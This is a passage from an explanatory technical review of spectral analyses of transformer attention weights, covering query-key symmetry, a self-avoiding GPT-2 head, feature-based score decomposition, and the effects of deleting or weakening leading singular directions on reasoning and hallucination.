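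| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Symmetry separates encoders from decoders fairly well, although ModernBERT scores about the same as the most symmetric decoders. Directionality is much less reliable. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has a more negative score than any decoder. Llama 3 8B appears twice in the full results, with scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

Each score also appears to describe a whole layer, computed from the sum of its heads' matrices. If one head has the matrix A and another has A^T, their sum is symmetric even if neither matrix is. O'Desky's survey measured heads individually and found that S was larger than chance in most of them, including those of a Mistral model. The score of zero for Mistral 7B therefore doesn't rule out some symmetry in its individual heads.

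Pretrained encoders and decoders differ in many ways besides their objective, so Saponati and colleagues also trained the same 12-layer architecture in both modes on the same data. The encoders' query-key matrices became more symmetric during training. The decoders' matrices stayed almost non-symmetric overall, with a strong skew-symmetric part in the middle layers. This experiment is much better evidence than the comparison of pretrained models that the objective causes the difference.

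They then tested whether encoders benefit from starting out symmetric, by setting W_K equal to W_Q before training:

| Layers | Training data | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
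| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The last column shows how much sooner the symmetric model reached the ordinary model's final loss. The symmetric start did better in five of the six comparisons, but the gains are smaller in the larger models, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

The test also changes more than symmetry. When W_K starts equal to W_Q, W_QK has no negative eigenvalues, so no token can start with a negative score for itself. The benefit could come from this early same-token attention rather than from symmetry. An experiment could separate the two by starting W_K as a copy of W_Q with the signs of half its columns reversed, which gives a symmetric W_QK with eigenvalues of both signs.

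### Sorting heads by singular values

Another analysis, informal and unreviewed, uses only the sizes of the singular values of W_QK and ignores signs and directions. It covers the Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. It divides each head's squared singular values by their mean, then uses a standard clustering algorithm to sort the heads into six groups by the shape of the resulting histogram. A gamma distribution closely fits the average histogram of each group. O'Desky's gamma fits, by contrast, describe the positive and negative eigenvalues of S.

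The algorithm returns as many groups as the user requests, and six was chosen only for ease of display. No one has matched the groups to functions such as induction.

Singular values do not determine what a head does. Multiplying W_QK by −1 leaves every singular value the same but reverses the order of the head's scores, so a head that attended most to matching tokens would now attend most to mismatched ones. Grouping heads by their singular values would put both heads in the same group. Such groups might still help researchers decide which heads to examine first, if heads in the same group turn out to behave alike.

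### Scores as interactions between features

Eigenvectors and singular vectors are convenient directions for describing a matrix, but the model may represent its concepts along others. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic break scores down by learned features instead. They train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few feature directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If x has features f_i with strengths a_i and y has features g_j with strengths b_j, the score becomes:

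x W_QK y^T = Σ a_i b_j (f_i W_QK g_j^T) + terms for constants and approximation errors

Each term shows how much one feature of the querying token and one feature of the attended token add to the score.

Features can overlap, but the singular vectors on each side are perpendicular. Suppose a head matches each of two features, f = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8), with itself, using the matrix f^T f + g^T g. A token with feature f then gives a score of 1.36 to another f token and 1.2 to a g token. The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along f + g and f − g, neither of which is a feature. If we set the smaller eigenvalue to zero, both scores become 1.28, because f and g have equal components along f + g and differ only along f − g.

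Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The heads involved attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". An earlier set of heads prepares this step by matching "first name" features on one token with "title before a name" features on the token before it. Because the two features differ, a measure of same-token matching could easily miss this.

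The feature method explains only one prompt at a time, and it depends on how well the autoencoders work. In one example, their approximation errors hid where an important feature came from. Eigenvalues and singular values are computed directly from the weights and apply to every prompt.

Both approaches have been applied to heads that check whether a statement is correct. When the model has to say whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so if they clash. The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues report that the eigenvalues of W_QK skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, but they give no figures and no comparison with other heads. A positive skew is not unusual, since O'Desky, using a related measure, found it in 57 per cent of heads.

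In their interventions, replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" on the query side of these heads shifted the heads' attention and flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". This shows that the heads' inputs affect the answer, but not whether the skew in their eigenvalues produces the matching. The skew might instead come mostly from directions that these prompts hardly use. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the heads' eigenvalues while keeping the overall size of W_QK the same, then measure both the heads' attention and the model's answers.

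## Can changing eigenvalues make a head attend to copies of the same token?

In the only head tested, shrinking and then reversing the negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part S raised the scores between copies of the same token. But the experiment only recalculated scores from the weights, without running the edited model. The rise alone is also weak evidence about this head, because the edit necessarily raises same-token scores in any head with negative eigenvalues. The head still grouped tokens by category after the edit, which is more informative.

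The experiment is part of an informal case study of GPT-2 small. A participant in an AI safety course did the study as a final project and posted the results online without peer review.

### What the head does

The head is number 5 in layer 1. Numbering starts at zero, so this is the model's second layer. After looking at the head's attention patterns in hundreds of sequences, the researcher summarised them in three rules:

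- A token attends to other tokens of the same category. For example, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" attends to "Tuesday".
- A token does not attend to itself or to other copies of itself.
- If the text so far contains no other member of its category, a token attends to the marker at the start of the text.

The rules held for colours, months, days, numbers and names, and even for verbs and logical operators. A head has to attend to some token even when no token is relevant. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it collects attention regardless of its content.

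An earlier survey of GPT-2 small's attention heads, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), described this head's role as succession or pairs. The survey trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the model's attention layers and inspected the ten features most strongly linked to each of its 144 heads. The description fits a head that connects one weekday or number with another, but it omits the fact that the head avoids copies.

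The survey could easily have missed this, because its features describe what a head writes to the residual stream, not which tokens it attends to. This head was one of only 14 whose ten features all seemed related. The survey treats that as weak evidence that a head has a single role, because ten features is a small number and a prominent role can hide another.

The same survey lists two duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, head 5 in layer 0 and head 0 in layer 3, which attend to earlier copies of the current token. They would be natural comparisons when explaining why this head avoids copies.

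### Measuring the behaviour

To trigger the behaviour reliably, the researcher shuffled words from hand-picked categories into a prompt that begins "blue sad cat purple purple 24 blue cat". The three rules define an expected attention pattern for this prompt. For example, the second "purple" should attend to "blue" but not to "cat" or the first "purple".

Let P_q be the total attention weight that token q gives to its expected tokens. The head's score is the average of this quantity over all the tokens q:

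−ln(P_q)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares an ideal head, which puts all its attention on the expected tokens and would score zero, with the real one. In the earlier example, "red" puts 84 per cent of its attention on "blue", for a score of 0.17. Reversing the negative eigenvalue cuts that share to 25 per cent and raises the score to about 1.4. A token with no earlier partner would score infinity unless the start marker counts as its expected token, as the third rule implies.

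This head had the lowest score in the model. The researcher derived the rules from this head, so we would expect it to follow them well, but the comparison shows that no other head behaves quite like it.

The score does not depend on where the rest of the attention goes. A head that puts half its attention on copies scores 0.69, and so does one that puts half on unrelated words. A worse score after a change could therefore mean that the head has stopped avoiding copies or that it has stopped recognising categories.

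### Which inputs matter

Four components contribute to a token's vector before it reaches this head: the token embeddings, the position embeddings, the attention heads of layer 0, and that layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. To find out which ones the head depends on, the researcher used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average across tokens so that the output no longer distinguishes between them.

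Ablating the token embeddings or the MLP made the score worse. Ablating the position embeddings or the attention layer had almost no effect. The researcher therefore approximated the head's input for every token in the vocabulary as:

E = W_E + MLP(W_E)

Here W_E contains the token embeddings, and E has one row for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. If this approximation is right, two copies of "cat" have the same vector wherever they appear, so the head must avoid copies because of the token's identity rather than its position.

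However, the prompt is a list of shuffled words, so the first attention layer has little context to add. In ordinary text, that layer might help show whether "May" is a month or a verb, and this could change which tokens the head attends to. E has only one row for "May", so it cannot represent the difference.

### The token-to-token map

With E in hand, the researcher could calculate a score for any pair of tokens without running the rest of the model:

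E W_QK E^T

Within a category, the off-diagonal entries are high and the diagonal entries are low. The head also doesn't attend to close variants of a token. The ten highest-scoring tokens for "red" are five versions of "green", three versions of "blue", and "Yellow" and "White". None is a version of "red", with or without a capital letter or a leading space. Nor does "east" attend to "East" or "Eastern".

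The researcher also used the Leiden algorithm, which finds closely connected groups in a network, to group about 3,000 common English tokens by the scores between them. The groups were surprisingly coherent, which supports the first rule. They don't support the second, because a head that attended to copies could produce the same groups.

Another analysis compared each pair's score with the cosine similarity of its two input vectors. The average score peaked at a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If two vectors with that similarity are equally long, their difference is about 32 per cent as long as either vector, so the head would be rejecting copies based on a fairly small component. But most pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the peak lies in a region with less data and more variable averages.

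The formula for the map leaves out the normalisation before the head and the learned constants in the queries and keys. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) includes these constants in its equations for the model's attention. The constant in the queries could change whether "green" gets a higher score than "red" when "red" is the query. It could also help explain the third rule if it adds a lot to the start marker's score, but the case study does not test this.

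The constants cancel if we take the sum of the scores that "red" and "green" give themselves and subtract the sum of the scores they give each other, because each token's bonus appears once in each sum. A negative result therefore still means that S has negative eigenvalues.

### The symmetric part does most of the work

To find out which half of W_QK produces the pattern, the researcher calculated the map separately for S and T. S alone reproduced the high scores within categories and the low scores on the diagonal, while T had almost no effect.

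Part of this result was inevitable, because T always gives a token a score of zero with itself. The test is informative about the other entries, where T could have mattered. The largest singular values of S and T, 1.86 and 1.35, are too close to justify ignoring T. The better evidence for ignoring it is that S alone reproduces the pattern and that T produces much smaller scores on the actual token vectors.

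### Why 33 negative eigenvalues are not a clue

S has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, as in every other head of GPT-2 small, including the two duplicate-token heads. The researcher reported that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative and took this to suggest a structural basis for the avoidance. O'Desky points out that 33 is the number of negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in absolute value.

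That count does not set the head apart either. A random half of the 128 eigenvalues would include 32 negative ones on average, give or take about three. The balanced-sign theorem fixes only the totals, so the largest 64 could have split unevenly. If the head's negative eigenvalues were generally much larger in magnitude than its positive ones, the count should have been well above 32.

Counting eigenvalues also leaves out their sizes and the positions of real tokens, so the argument depends on what happens when the eigenvalues change.

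### Scaling the negative eigenvalues

The researcher multiplied each negative eigenvalue of S by a factor α, left the positive ones alone, rebuilt the matrix and recalculated the map. The edited matrix did not include T. The three values of α have quite different effects:

| α | Effect on the negative eigenvalues | Non-zero eigenvalues of the edited matrix | Could ordinary W_Q and W_K produce it? |
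|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% stronger | 64 positive, 64 negative | no |
| 0 | removed | 64 positive | yes |
| −0.5 | reversed at half strength | 128 positive | no |

As α fell, the diagonal of the researcher's heat maps became brighter, which means that each token's scores for itself and its copies rose. The blocks of high scores within categories remained visible. The write-up shows this only in pictures and does not report how much the diagonal rose relative to the rest of each block.

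The last two columns of the table are based on the assumption that the edit covered all 64 negative eigenvalues, as the researcher's outline of the code suggests. If the calculation kept only the 64 largest eigenvalues, it changed 33 negative ones and discarded the smaller half of the spectrum. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to determine which eigenvalues the calculation kept.

The head's width limits the matrix to 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and only the matrix for α = 0 is within that limit. One way to produce it is to set both W_Q and W_K to the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

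### What the algebra already guarantees

It was certain in advance that the diagonal would rise. The edited score of a token with itself is:

original score + (1 − α) Σ |λ_i| (p_i · x)²

The sum runs over the negative eigenvalues, and none of its terms can be negative. Lowering α therefore cannot reduce any token's score with itself, and it raises that score for every token with a component along one of the corresponding directions. The same would happen in a duplicate-token head.

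It doesn't help to compare the diagonal with the rest of the map. For any two tokens x and y, the edit raises the total described above (their scores with themselves minus their scores for each other) by:

(1 − α) Σ |λ_i| (p_i · (x − y))²

This is also never negative for α below 1, so over each pair as a whole, scores can only shift from the other token towards copies of the same token. When α reaches zero, no two tokens can both score each other higher than themselves.

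The algebra also supports part of the researcher's explanation. Suppose that, in the map calculated from S alone, every member of a category scores some other member higher than itself. Then each member of the highest-scoring pair in that category must score the other higher than itself, because S gives the pair the same score in both directions. This is impossible unless S has negative eigenvalues, so they are necessary, but not sufficient, for this kind of avoidance in the symmetric map.

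An experiment could still measure how easily the preference changes. For each pair that avoids same-token attention, the total above changes sign at some α between 0 and 1. A switch at 0.9 means the pair only barely preferred the other token, and a switch near 0 means the pair has almost no positive contribution. The study tested α at 1.1, 0 and −0.5, but not at any value between 0 and 1, where the switches happen.

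The persistence of the category blocks is more interesting because the algebra doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that recognising categories depends heavily on the positive eigenvalues, while the negative ones help to distinguish members of the same category. The red and blue example separates the two functions in exactly this way, but in a real head every eigenvector could contribute to both.

Even this pattern needs a comparison, because less specific edits could also produce it. For example, an experimenter could add a positive multiple of the identity matrix to S. If all token vectors have the same length, this raises every token's score with itself by the same amount and raises its score with any other token by less. The diagonal would become brighter, and the category blocks could stay visible if the addition were modest, even though the edit doesn't depend on the head's eigenvectors.

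The case study has no random-direction control of this kind, so it is unclear whether the head's own negative directions separate copies from category members better than random directions would.

### From calculated scores to the running model

The three rules describe attention in the running model, but the scaling experiment only measures scores calculated outside it. The experiment never passes the edited scores through the softmax, where a copy's share of attention also depends on the scores of related words and the start marker. A copy's score could rise substantially and still be too low for the copy to receive much attention. The researcher had a measure based on real attention weights, −ln(P_q), but the write-up does not report its value after the edit.

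It also does not report how well the map predicts the head's scores in ordinary text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* makes a similar measurement in a different part of GPT-2 small, where it explains how one head's output affects another head's attention scores through pairs of learned features. Eight pairs accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in those scores over 100 prompts. Measuring the share of variance that this head's context-free map explains would show how much the map leaves out.

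The effect on the model's predictions is also unknown. More attention to copies changes what the head writes, but the later layers might make little use of the difference. The survey did test how another head affects predictions. When each head in layer 10 was removed in turn, losing head 2 did the most damage on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. No comparable test shows which predictions depend on the self-avoiding head, or whether those predictions change when its negative eigenvalues are changed.

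The case study describes the edit as giving direct causal control over same-token attention. This is accurate for the calculated scores, because it follows from the algebra. The conclusion says only that the results point to a possible causal link between the spectrum and the head's function.

There is no known independent replication of the scaling experiment. The closest work is O'Desky's survey, which includes this head but doesn't repeat the edit or check whether any of the other thirteen models has a head that behaves the same way.

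## What is lost when a model's leading query-key directions are removed?

In the one study that has tested this closely, removing the leading directions of W_Q and W_K made language models much worse at multi-step problems. Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest 1 per cent of directions from these weights in nine layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 57.8 to 32.7, while random changes of the same size lowered it by only 2.6 points. But another of the study's controls is hard to reconcile with the deleted directions being essential. Some of the study's tables also contradict each other, and there is no known replication.

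### Earlier deletions

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) made the surprising finding that deleting singular values could improve a model. *The Truth is in There* introduced their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which keeps the largest singular values of one weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For each model and task, they used a fifth of the data to search for the best matrix, layer and number of values to keep, and tested on the rest. LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact, a test of factual knowledge, from 13.1 to 24.0 per cent, though most other gains were smaller.

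When GPT-J got a fact wrong, it often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of", and removing the weak directions let it give the right answer. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes these generic answers as words that tend to follow the preceding word whatever the context. *Compress to Impress* (2025) reran LASER and found average gains of 8.2 points for GPT-J and 3.3 points for RoBERTa.

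However, the gains came mainly from the later MLP layers. Removing many of the weak directions from GPT-J's query and key matrices did little harm but hardly improved the model.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) seemed to find the opposite in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They sorted the singular values of each weight matrix in Pythia, a small language model, into ten equal groups by size. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as all the query matrices. For every type, deleting the largest tenth sharply worsened the model's predictions. The smallest tenth also mattered in the MLP matrices, but in the query and key matrices, deleting smaller singular values did less damage.

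Fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) explains part of the disagreement. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest values from BERT and then fine-tuned it, its accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned it first, the same deletion severely reduced its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning them after the deletion.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, and hardly at all on query and key weights. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that large singular values were already known to matter. Their study adds a much smaller deletion, a wider range of controls and a possible explanation based on attention scores.

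### Why a few strong directions could produce extreme scores

Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Each singular direction contributes σ_k (x · u_k)(y · v_k) to an attention score. Suppose x · u_k and y · v_k are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Their product has a kurtosis of 9, because it is extreme whenever both factors are large. If n equally strong directions contribute independently, the kurtosis of the total is 3 + 6/n, which falls from 4 for six directions to 3.1 for sixty because extreme values average out more as directions are added.

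Real contributions are neither independent nor equally strong. For pairs of tokens a fixed distance apart, Shihab and colleagues prove a more general bound:

kurtosis of the scores ≥ 3 + (1 − η) c / (Λ² r)

Here r is the participation ratio of the squared singular values. The other three quantities depend on the text:

- c measures how heavy-tailed the individual contributions are, with much more weight on the strong directions. It must be positive.
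- Λ is an upper limit on how much the contributions can vary together before they are multiplied by their singular values.
- η is the largest share of the heavy tails that interactions between directions can cancel. It must be less than 1.

The proof uses the fourth cumulant, which equals (kurtosis − 3) times the square of the variance. For the whole score, the fourth cumulant is at least (1 − η) c Σ σ_k⁴, and the variance is at most Λ Σ σ_k². Dividing the first limit by the square of the second gives the bound, because (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴ is the participation ratio.

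The researchers selected 39 layers across four models, using a rule that depends only on the weights and favours layers with strong leading directions. To check the assumptions, they sampled 64,000 pairs of tokens per model from GSM8K training problems. The bound was reliably above 3 in 28 of the 39 layers. They also edited the other 11, but the theorem is not informative for those.

Even in the 28 layers, the guarantee is weak. Llama's median values of c = 3.4, Λ = 1.36, η = 0.44 and r = 6.2 give a minimum kurtosis of about 3.17. The participation ratio is far below the median of 48.5 in O'Desky's survey, which covered all layers of fourteen models. Measured kurtosis was often much higher than the minimum and tended to rise as the spectrum became more concentrated, with median correlations of 0.69 to 0.80.

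High kurtosis also doesn't guarantee focused attention. Very low scores raise it as much as very high ones do, and doubling all the scores makes attention sharper but leaves kurtosis unchanged. The theorem compares pairs at the same distance across many texts, whereas the softmax compares one token's scores at many distances.

### Three ways to delete the leading directions

All four models use rotary position embeddings, so a head has a different query-key product at each distance between tokens. The researchers tried three ways to handle this.

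The simplest edit averages the query-key product over many position pairs and deletes the leading directions of that average. But using one fixed matrix for all pairs changes the head's attention even before anything is deleted. The study reports no scores for a fixed matrix with its leading directions intact, so the effect of the deletion can't be separated from the effect of fixing the matrix. The study therefore uses this edit only as a diagnostic.

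Their main edit treats W_Q and W_K separately. For each head, they decompose each matrix, set its largest 1 per cent of singular values to zero and put it back into the model. They round up, so a head with 128 directions loses two from each matrix. The model then applies rotary embeddings as usual. At distance δ, the product changes by:

ΔW_Q R(δ) W_K^T + W_Q R(δ) ΔW_K^T + ΔW_Q R(δ) ΔW_K^T

Deleting the leading directions of W_Q and W_K separately usually differs from deleting those of their product. Suppose, ignoring rotation, that W_Q has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), while W_K has rows (1, 0) and (0, 4). Their product has singular values 3 and 4, so deleting its leading direction would remove the 4 and leave the 3. But W_Q's leading direction is the first and W_K's is the second, so deleting both makes the product zero, and the head stops distinguishing between tokens.

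The result also depends on how the product is split between the two matrices. If W_Q and W_K both have rows (√3, 0) and (0, 2), the product is the same as before, but deleting the leading direction of each matrix separately now removes exactly the product's largest singular value, 4. Two heads with identical attention can therefore respond very differently to the same procedure. Rotary embeddings limit the ways to split the same product but still allow more than one.

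The third edit is the compromise described earlier, which changes W_Q and W_K to come as close as possible to deleting the product's leading directions. These changes can't exceed those in the separate edit in rank or total size.

On new pairs, they then measure what share of the resulting change lies within the product's leading directions. In the first toy example, separate deletion removes both 3 and 4, so the share is 4² / (3² + 4²), or 0.64. In the real models, the share was 0.44 to 0.52 for separate deletion and 0.72 to 0.79 for the fitted edit.

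A high share means the change points in the right directions, but the change could still be far too small. The researchers define a second measure for this, the relative error between the desired and actual change, but report no values for it. It is therefore unknown how much of the leading part the fitted edit removes.

### What the models lost

The researchers tested each model on five benchmarks. Besides GSM8K, these were science questions (ARC-Challenge), reading comprehension (DROP), a mixed set of difficult tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH) and exam questions answered step by step (MMLU-CoT). These are the average scores when only query and key weights change, followed by the share of each edit that lands on target:

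| Edit or measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no edit | 57.9 | 66.2 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Score after random change | 54.8 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| Score after separate deletion | 35.1 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Score after fitted edit | 32.4 | 35.6 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| Score with fixed average, leading directions deleted | 30.6 | 33.5 | 28.9 | 27.1 |
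| Share on target, separate deletion | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Share on target, fitted edit | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Separate deletion lowered every model's average score by more than 20 points, while random changes lowered it by about 3. It lowered scores more than the average of five random changes in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant in all of them except Mistral on MMLU-CoT and Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge. The damage varied a lot from task to task, with models keeping between 42 and 89 per cent of their original scores.

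The fitted edit did slightly more damage than separate deletion, as we would expect if the product's leading directions matter most. Shihab and colleagues estimate that each 0.10 increase in the share on target goes with a further loss of 6.8 points. The relationship in the table appears much weaker. Going from separate deletion to the fitted edit raises Llama's share by 0.27, but Llama loses only 2.7 more points, or about 1 point per 0.10. The figures for the other three models are similar.

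Partial weakening had intermediate effects. Multiplying Llama's leading singular values by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 lowered its GSM8K score to 53.9, 46.8 and 38.6. The edit also impaired models with further training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, lost 23.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 1.3 for a random change.

Llama's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by only 0.10 on Wikipedia text. A model can therefore look almost intact on ordinary text while failing many maths problems. Predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article probably rarely requires tracking several quantities at once.

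Scores also fell on three tests outside the five benchmarks. On a test of coreference (working out which earlier person or thing a phrase refers to) in long texts, the score fell from 73.6 to 61.8. Instruction following and common-sense reasoning fell by only 3.5 and 1.9 points. Shihab and colleagues call the coreference test non-mathematical, but they built it from GSM8K templates with the names and numbers changed. The drop is evidence that the edit makes the model worse at keeping track of who has what, at least in texts that closely resemble the maths problems. They report no random control for these three tests.

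### Do the controls support the explanation?

The 1 per cent of directions deleted from each model accounts for 31 to 41 per cent of the squared size of the edited matrices. The researchers therefore needed to show that the damage doesn't come simply from making a large change. They compared several edits of Llama's query and key weights:

| Edit | Average score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 0 |
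| Leading directions deleted | 35.1 | 22.8 |
| Random change with the same singular values | 54.8 | 3.1 |
| Leading directions replaced by random ones of equal strength | 50.9 | 7.0 |
| Noise outside the leading directions | 54.4 | 3.5 |
| Same number of weakest directions deleted | 57.3 | 0.6 |

The random change is a good control for size because it has the same rank and singular values as the deleted part but points in other directions. The comparison with the weakest directions is much less informative, because they account for less than 0.1 per cent of the squared size. Deleting the weaker half of all directions is a stronger test, and it left Llama's GSM8K score unchanged.

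The replacement control gives the most puzzling result. It removes the same leading directions as the main edit, then adds random ones of equal strength. The loss is 7 points, compared with 22.8 for the main edit, so adding random directions to the damaged matrices somehow restores 15.8 points. Shihab and colleagues take the 7-point loss as evidence that the learned directions matter, since it is larger than the loss from a purely random change, but that does not explain the recovery.

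If the model needs the information in its leading directions, replacing them with random ones shouldn't restore its performance. The reduced size of the matrices doesn't seem to explain the loss, because enlarging the surviving directions to restore the original size gave a GSM8K score of 31.9, slightly worse than the 32.7 without enlargement. The study offers no explanation, so this control would be a good place to start for anyone repeating it.

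The noise control raises a similar question. The researchers adjusted the noise so that the variance of the attention scores would match that of the model with deleted directions. Deleting strong directions would normally reduce this variance and adding noise would increase it, yet they report a typical mismatch of only 2.6 per cent.

### Other parts of the model

The researchers also deleted leading directions from the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on, and from the MLPs. These are the points that Llama lost:

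| Edited weights | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | DROP | BBH | MMLU-CoT | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 25.1 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| Value and output | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.08 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 32.4 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 0.22 |
| Random change | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

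The MLP edit lowered scores on BBH and MMLU-CoT more than the query-key edit did, and the researchers conclude that query-key weights are not uniquely important. However, their full per-model results show larger losses for what appears to be the same query-key edit, 20.1 points on BBH and 26.9 on MMLU-CoT. With those figures, the query-key edit would be the most damaging on all five benchmarks.

In both sets of figures, deleting the leading directions of the other weights does far more harm than a random change, so those weights matter too. But the comparison isn't a fair ranking of the components, because the edits remove different amounts from each.

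The results also vary from layer to layer. Editing layer 20 alone lowered the GSM8K score by 21.2 points, almost as much as the 25.1-point drop from editing all nine layers together, although the layer-by-layer results list that drop as 34.3 points. Editing each even-numbered layer lowered the score more than editing the odd-numbered layers next to it, and the study doesn't explain why.

The loss might come mainly from a few heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K caused a drop of about 41 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for five random heads. Removing the leading directions from one head at a time would show whether the same heads account for the loss here.

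### From attention scores to wrong answers

Shihab and colleagues propose that concentrated singular values make attention scores heavy-tailed, which lowers attention entropy. In their account, the head then focuses on relevant tokens, and the model makes fewer binding errors, such as attributing Anna's apples to Ben. If so, deleting the leading directions should reverse each step.

They measured the steps on 400 examples, before and after the deletion:

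| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Kurtosis of attention scores | −31% |
| Attention entropy in selected heads | +42% |
| Attention on relevant tokens | −18 percentage points |
| Answers with binding errors | +21 percentage points |

All four changes go in the expected direction. Two members of the team classified the errors without knowing which answers came from the edited model, and a third settled disagreements. Binding errors rose from 12 to 33 per cent of answers, while arithmetic errors rose only from 20 to 24 per cent, so the edit seems to harm the model's ability to keep track of quantities more than its ability to calculate. The share of answers with no listed error fell from 40 to 8 per cent, so the edited model did much worse on these examples than on GSM8K as a whole.

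The theorem supports only the first link, from concentration to heavy-tailed scores, and it gives a minimum kurtosis but doesn't predict the 31 per cent drop. The other links are correlations. Entropy, for example, could rise because deleting strong directions makes the scores smaller and hence more even, regardless of kurtosis. Results for the random controls would help to rule this out, but the researchers don't report these four measures for them.

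In a regression testing how well the changes in attention account for the errors, including entropy and attention on relevant tokens reduced the estimated direct effect of the edit by 46 per cent. But the experiment didn't vary these two quantities independently, and the model might attend to the wrong tokens because it has already failed to represent the problem correctly. Restoring the original attention weights in the edited model would be a more direct test. Many of the binding errors should then disappear if the changes in attention cause them.

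Concentration alone is not enough, because the singular values also have to belong to the right directions. Rearranging the singular directions while keeping every singular value made the model worse at several tasks, even though the participation ratio stayed the same.

### The nearest independent test

The closest later experiment is much less selective. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) deleted every singular value larger than expected in a random matrix. They did this to the query, key, value and output matrices of Mistral-7B all at once. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.7 to 26.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its accuracy on two other benchmarks also fell almost to chance.

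This confirms that large singular values matter, but it does not show that a few leading query-key directions do. On average, the edit removed about 1,500 of the 4,096 singular values in each query matrix, which accounted for 87.5 per cent of the matrix's squared size. Dewage and colleagues deleted similar numbers of small singular values, but in other models and without matching the total size removed.

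They also found that deleting about 7,000 small singular values from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, with no other changes, reduced its MMLU accuracy from 66.0 to 25.4 per cent. The harm from removing a model's weak directions therefore depends on which matrices they come from.

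## Can spectral edits steer attention towards or away from chosen content?

Spectral edits can make a model rely much more on chosen parts of a prompt, although random directions often work almost as well as learned ones. Steering a model away from unwanted content is less well established. Weakening the leading directions of W_QK made one vision-language model mention fewer objects that were not in the picture, but the effect was much smaller in two others.

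### Weakening the leading directions

A vision-language model reads images as well as text. When it describes a picture of a meal, it may mention a fork that isn't there because meals often come with forks. Researchers call this object hallucination. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the leading directions of W_QK carry such general expectations, which can outweigh the evidence in the image. They weaken these directions once, in the weights, and run the model as usual.

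For each head, they multiply the k largest singular values of W_QK by 1 − α. The score that x gives y then falls by:

α Σ σ_i (x · u_i)(y · v_i), summed over the k leading directions

The new score from x to y is what the original score would be if y's component along each v_i were smaller by a fraction α. Setting α to 1 removes these components, and values above 1 reverse their sign. The edit therefore applies to every token in every prompt, and nobody chooses which content it affects.

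Because several heads share W_K, only W_Q changes. If ΔW is the intended change to W_QK, the change to W_Q is:

ΔW_Q = ΔW W_K (W_K^T W_K + λI)^-1

The small number λ keeps the calculation stable. The whole edit takes 6 to 10 seconds on one GPU and adds no overhead when the model runs.

The formula leaves out rotary position embeddings. With them, the change to the score for tokens a distance δ apart is x ΔW_Q R(δ) W_K^T y^T, which generally doesn't remove the leading directions of the head's query-key product at that distance. This matters for captions of about 200 tokens, because their last words are at least that many tokens from the image.

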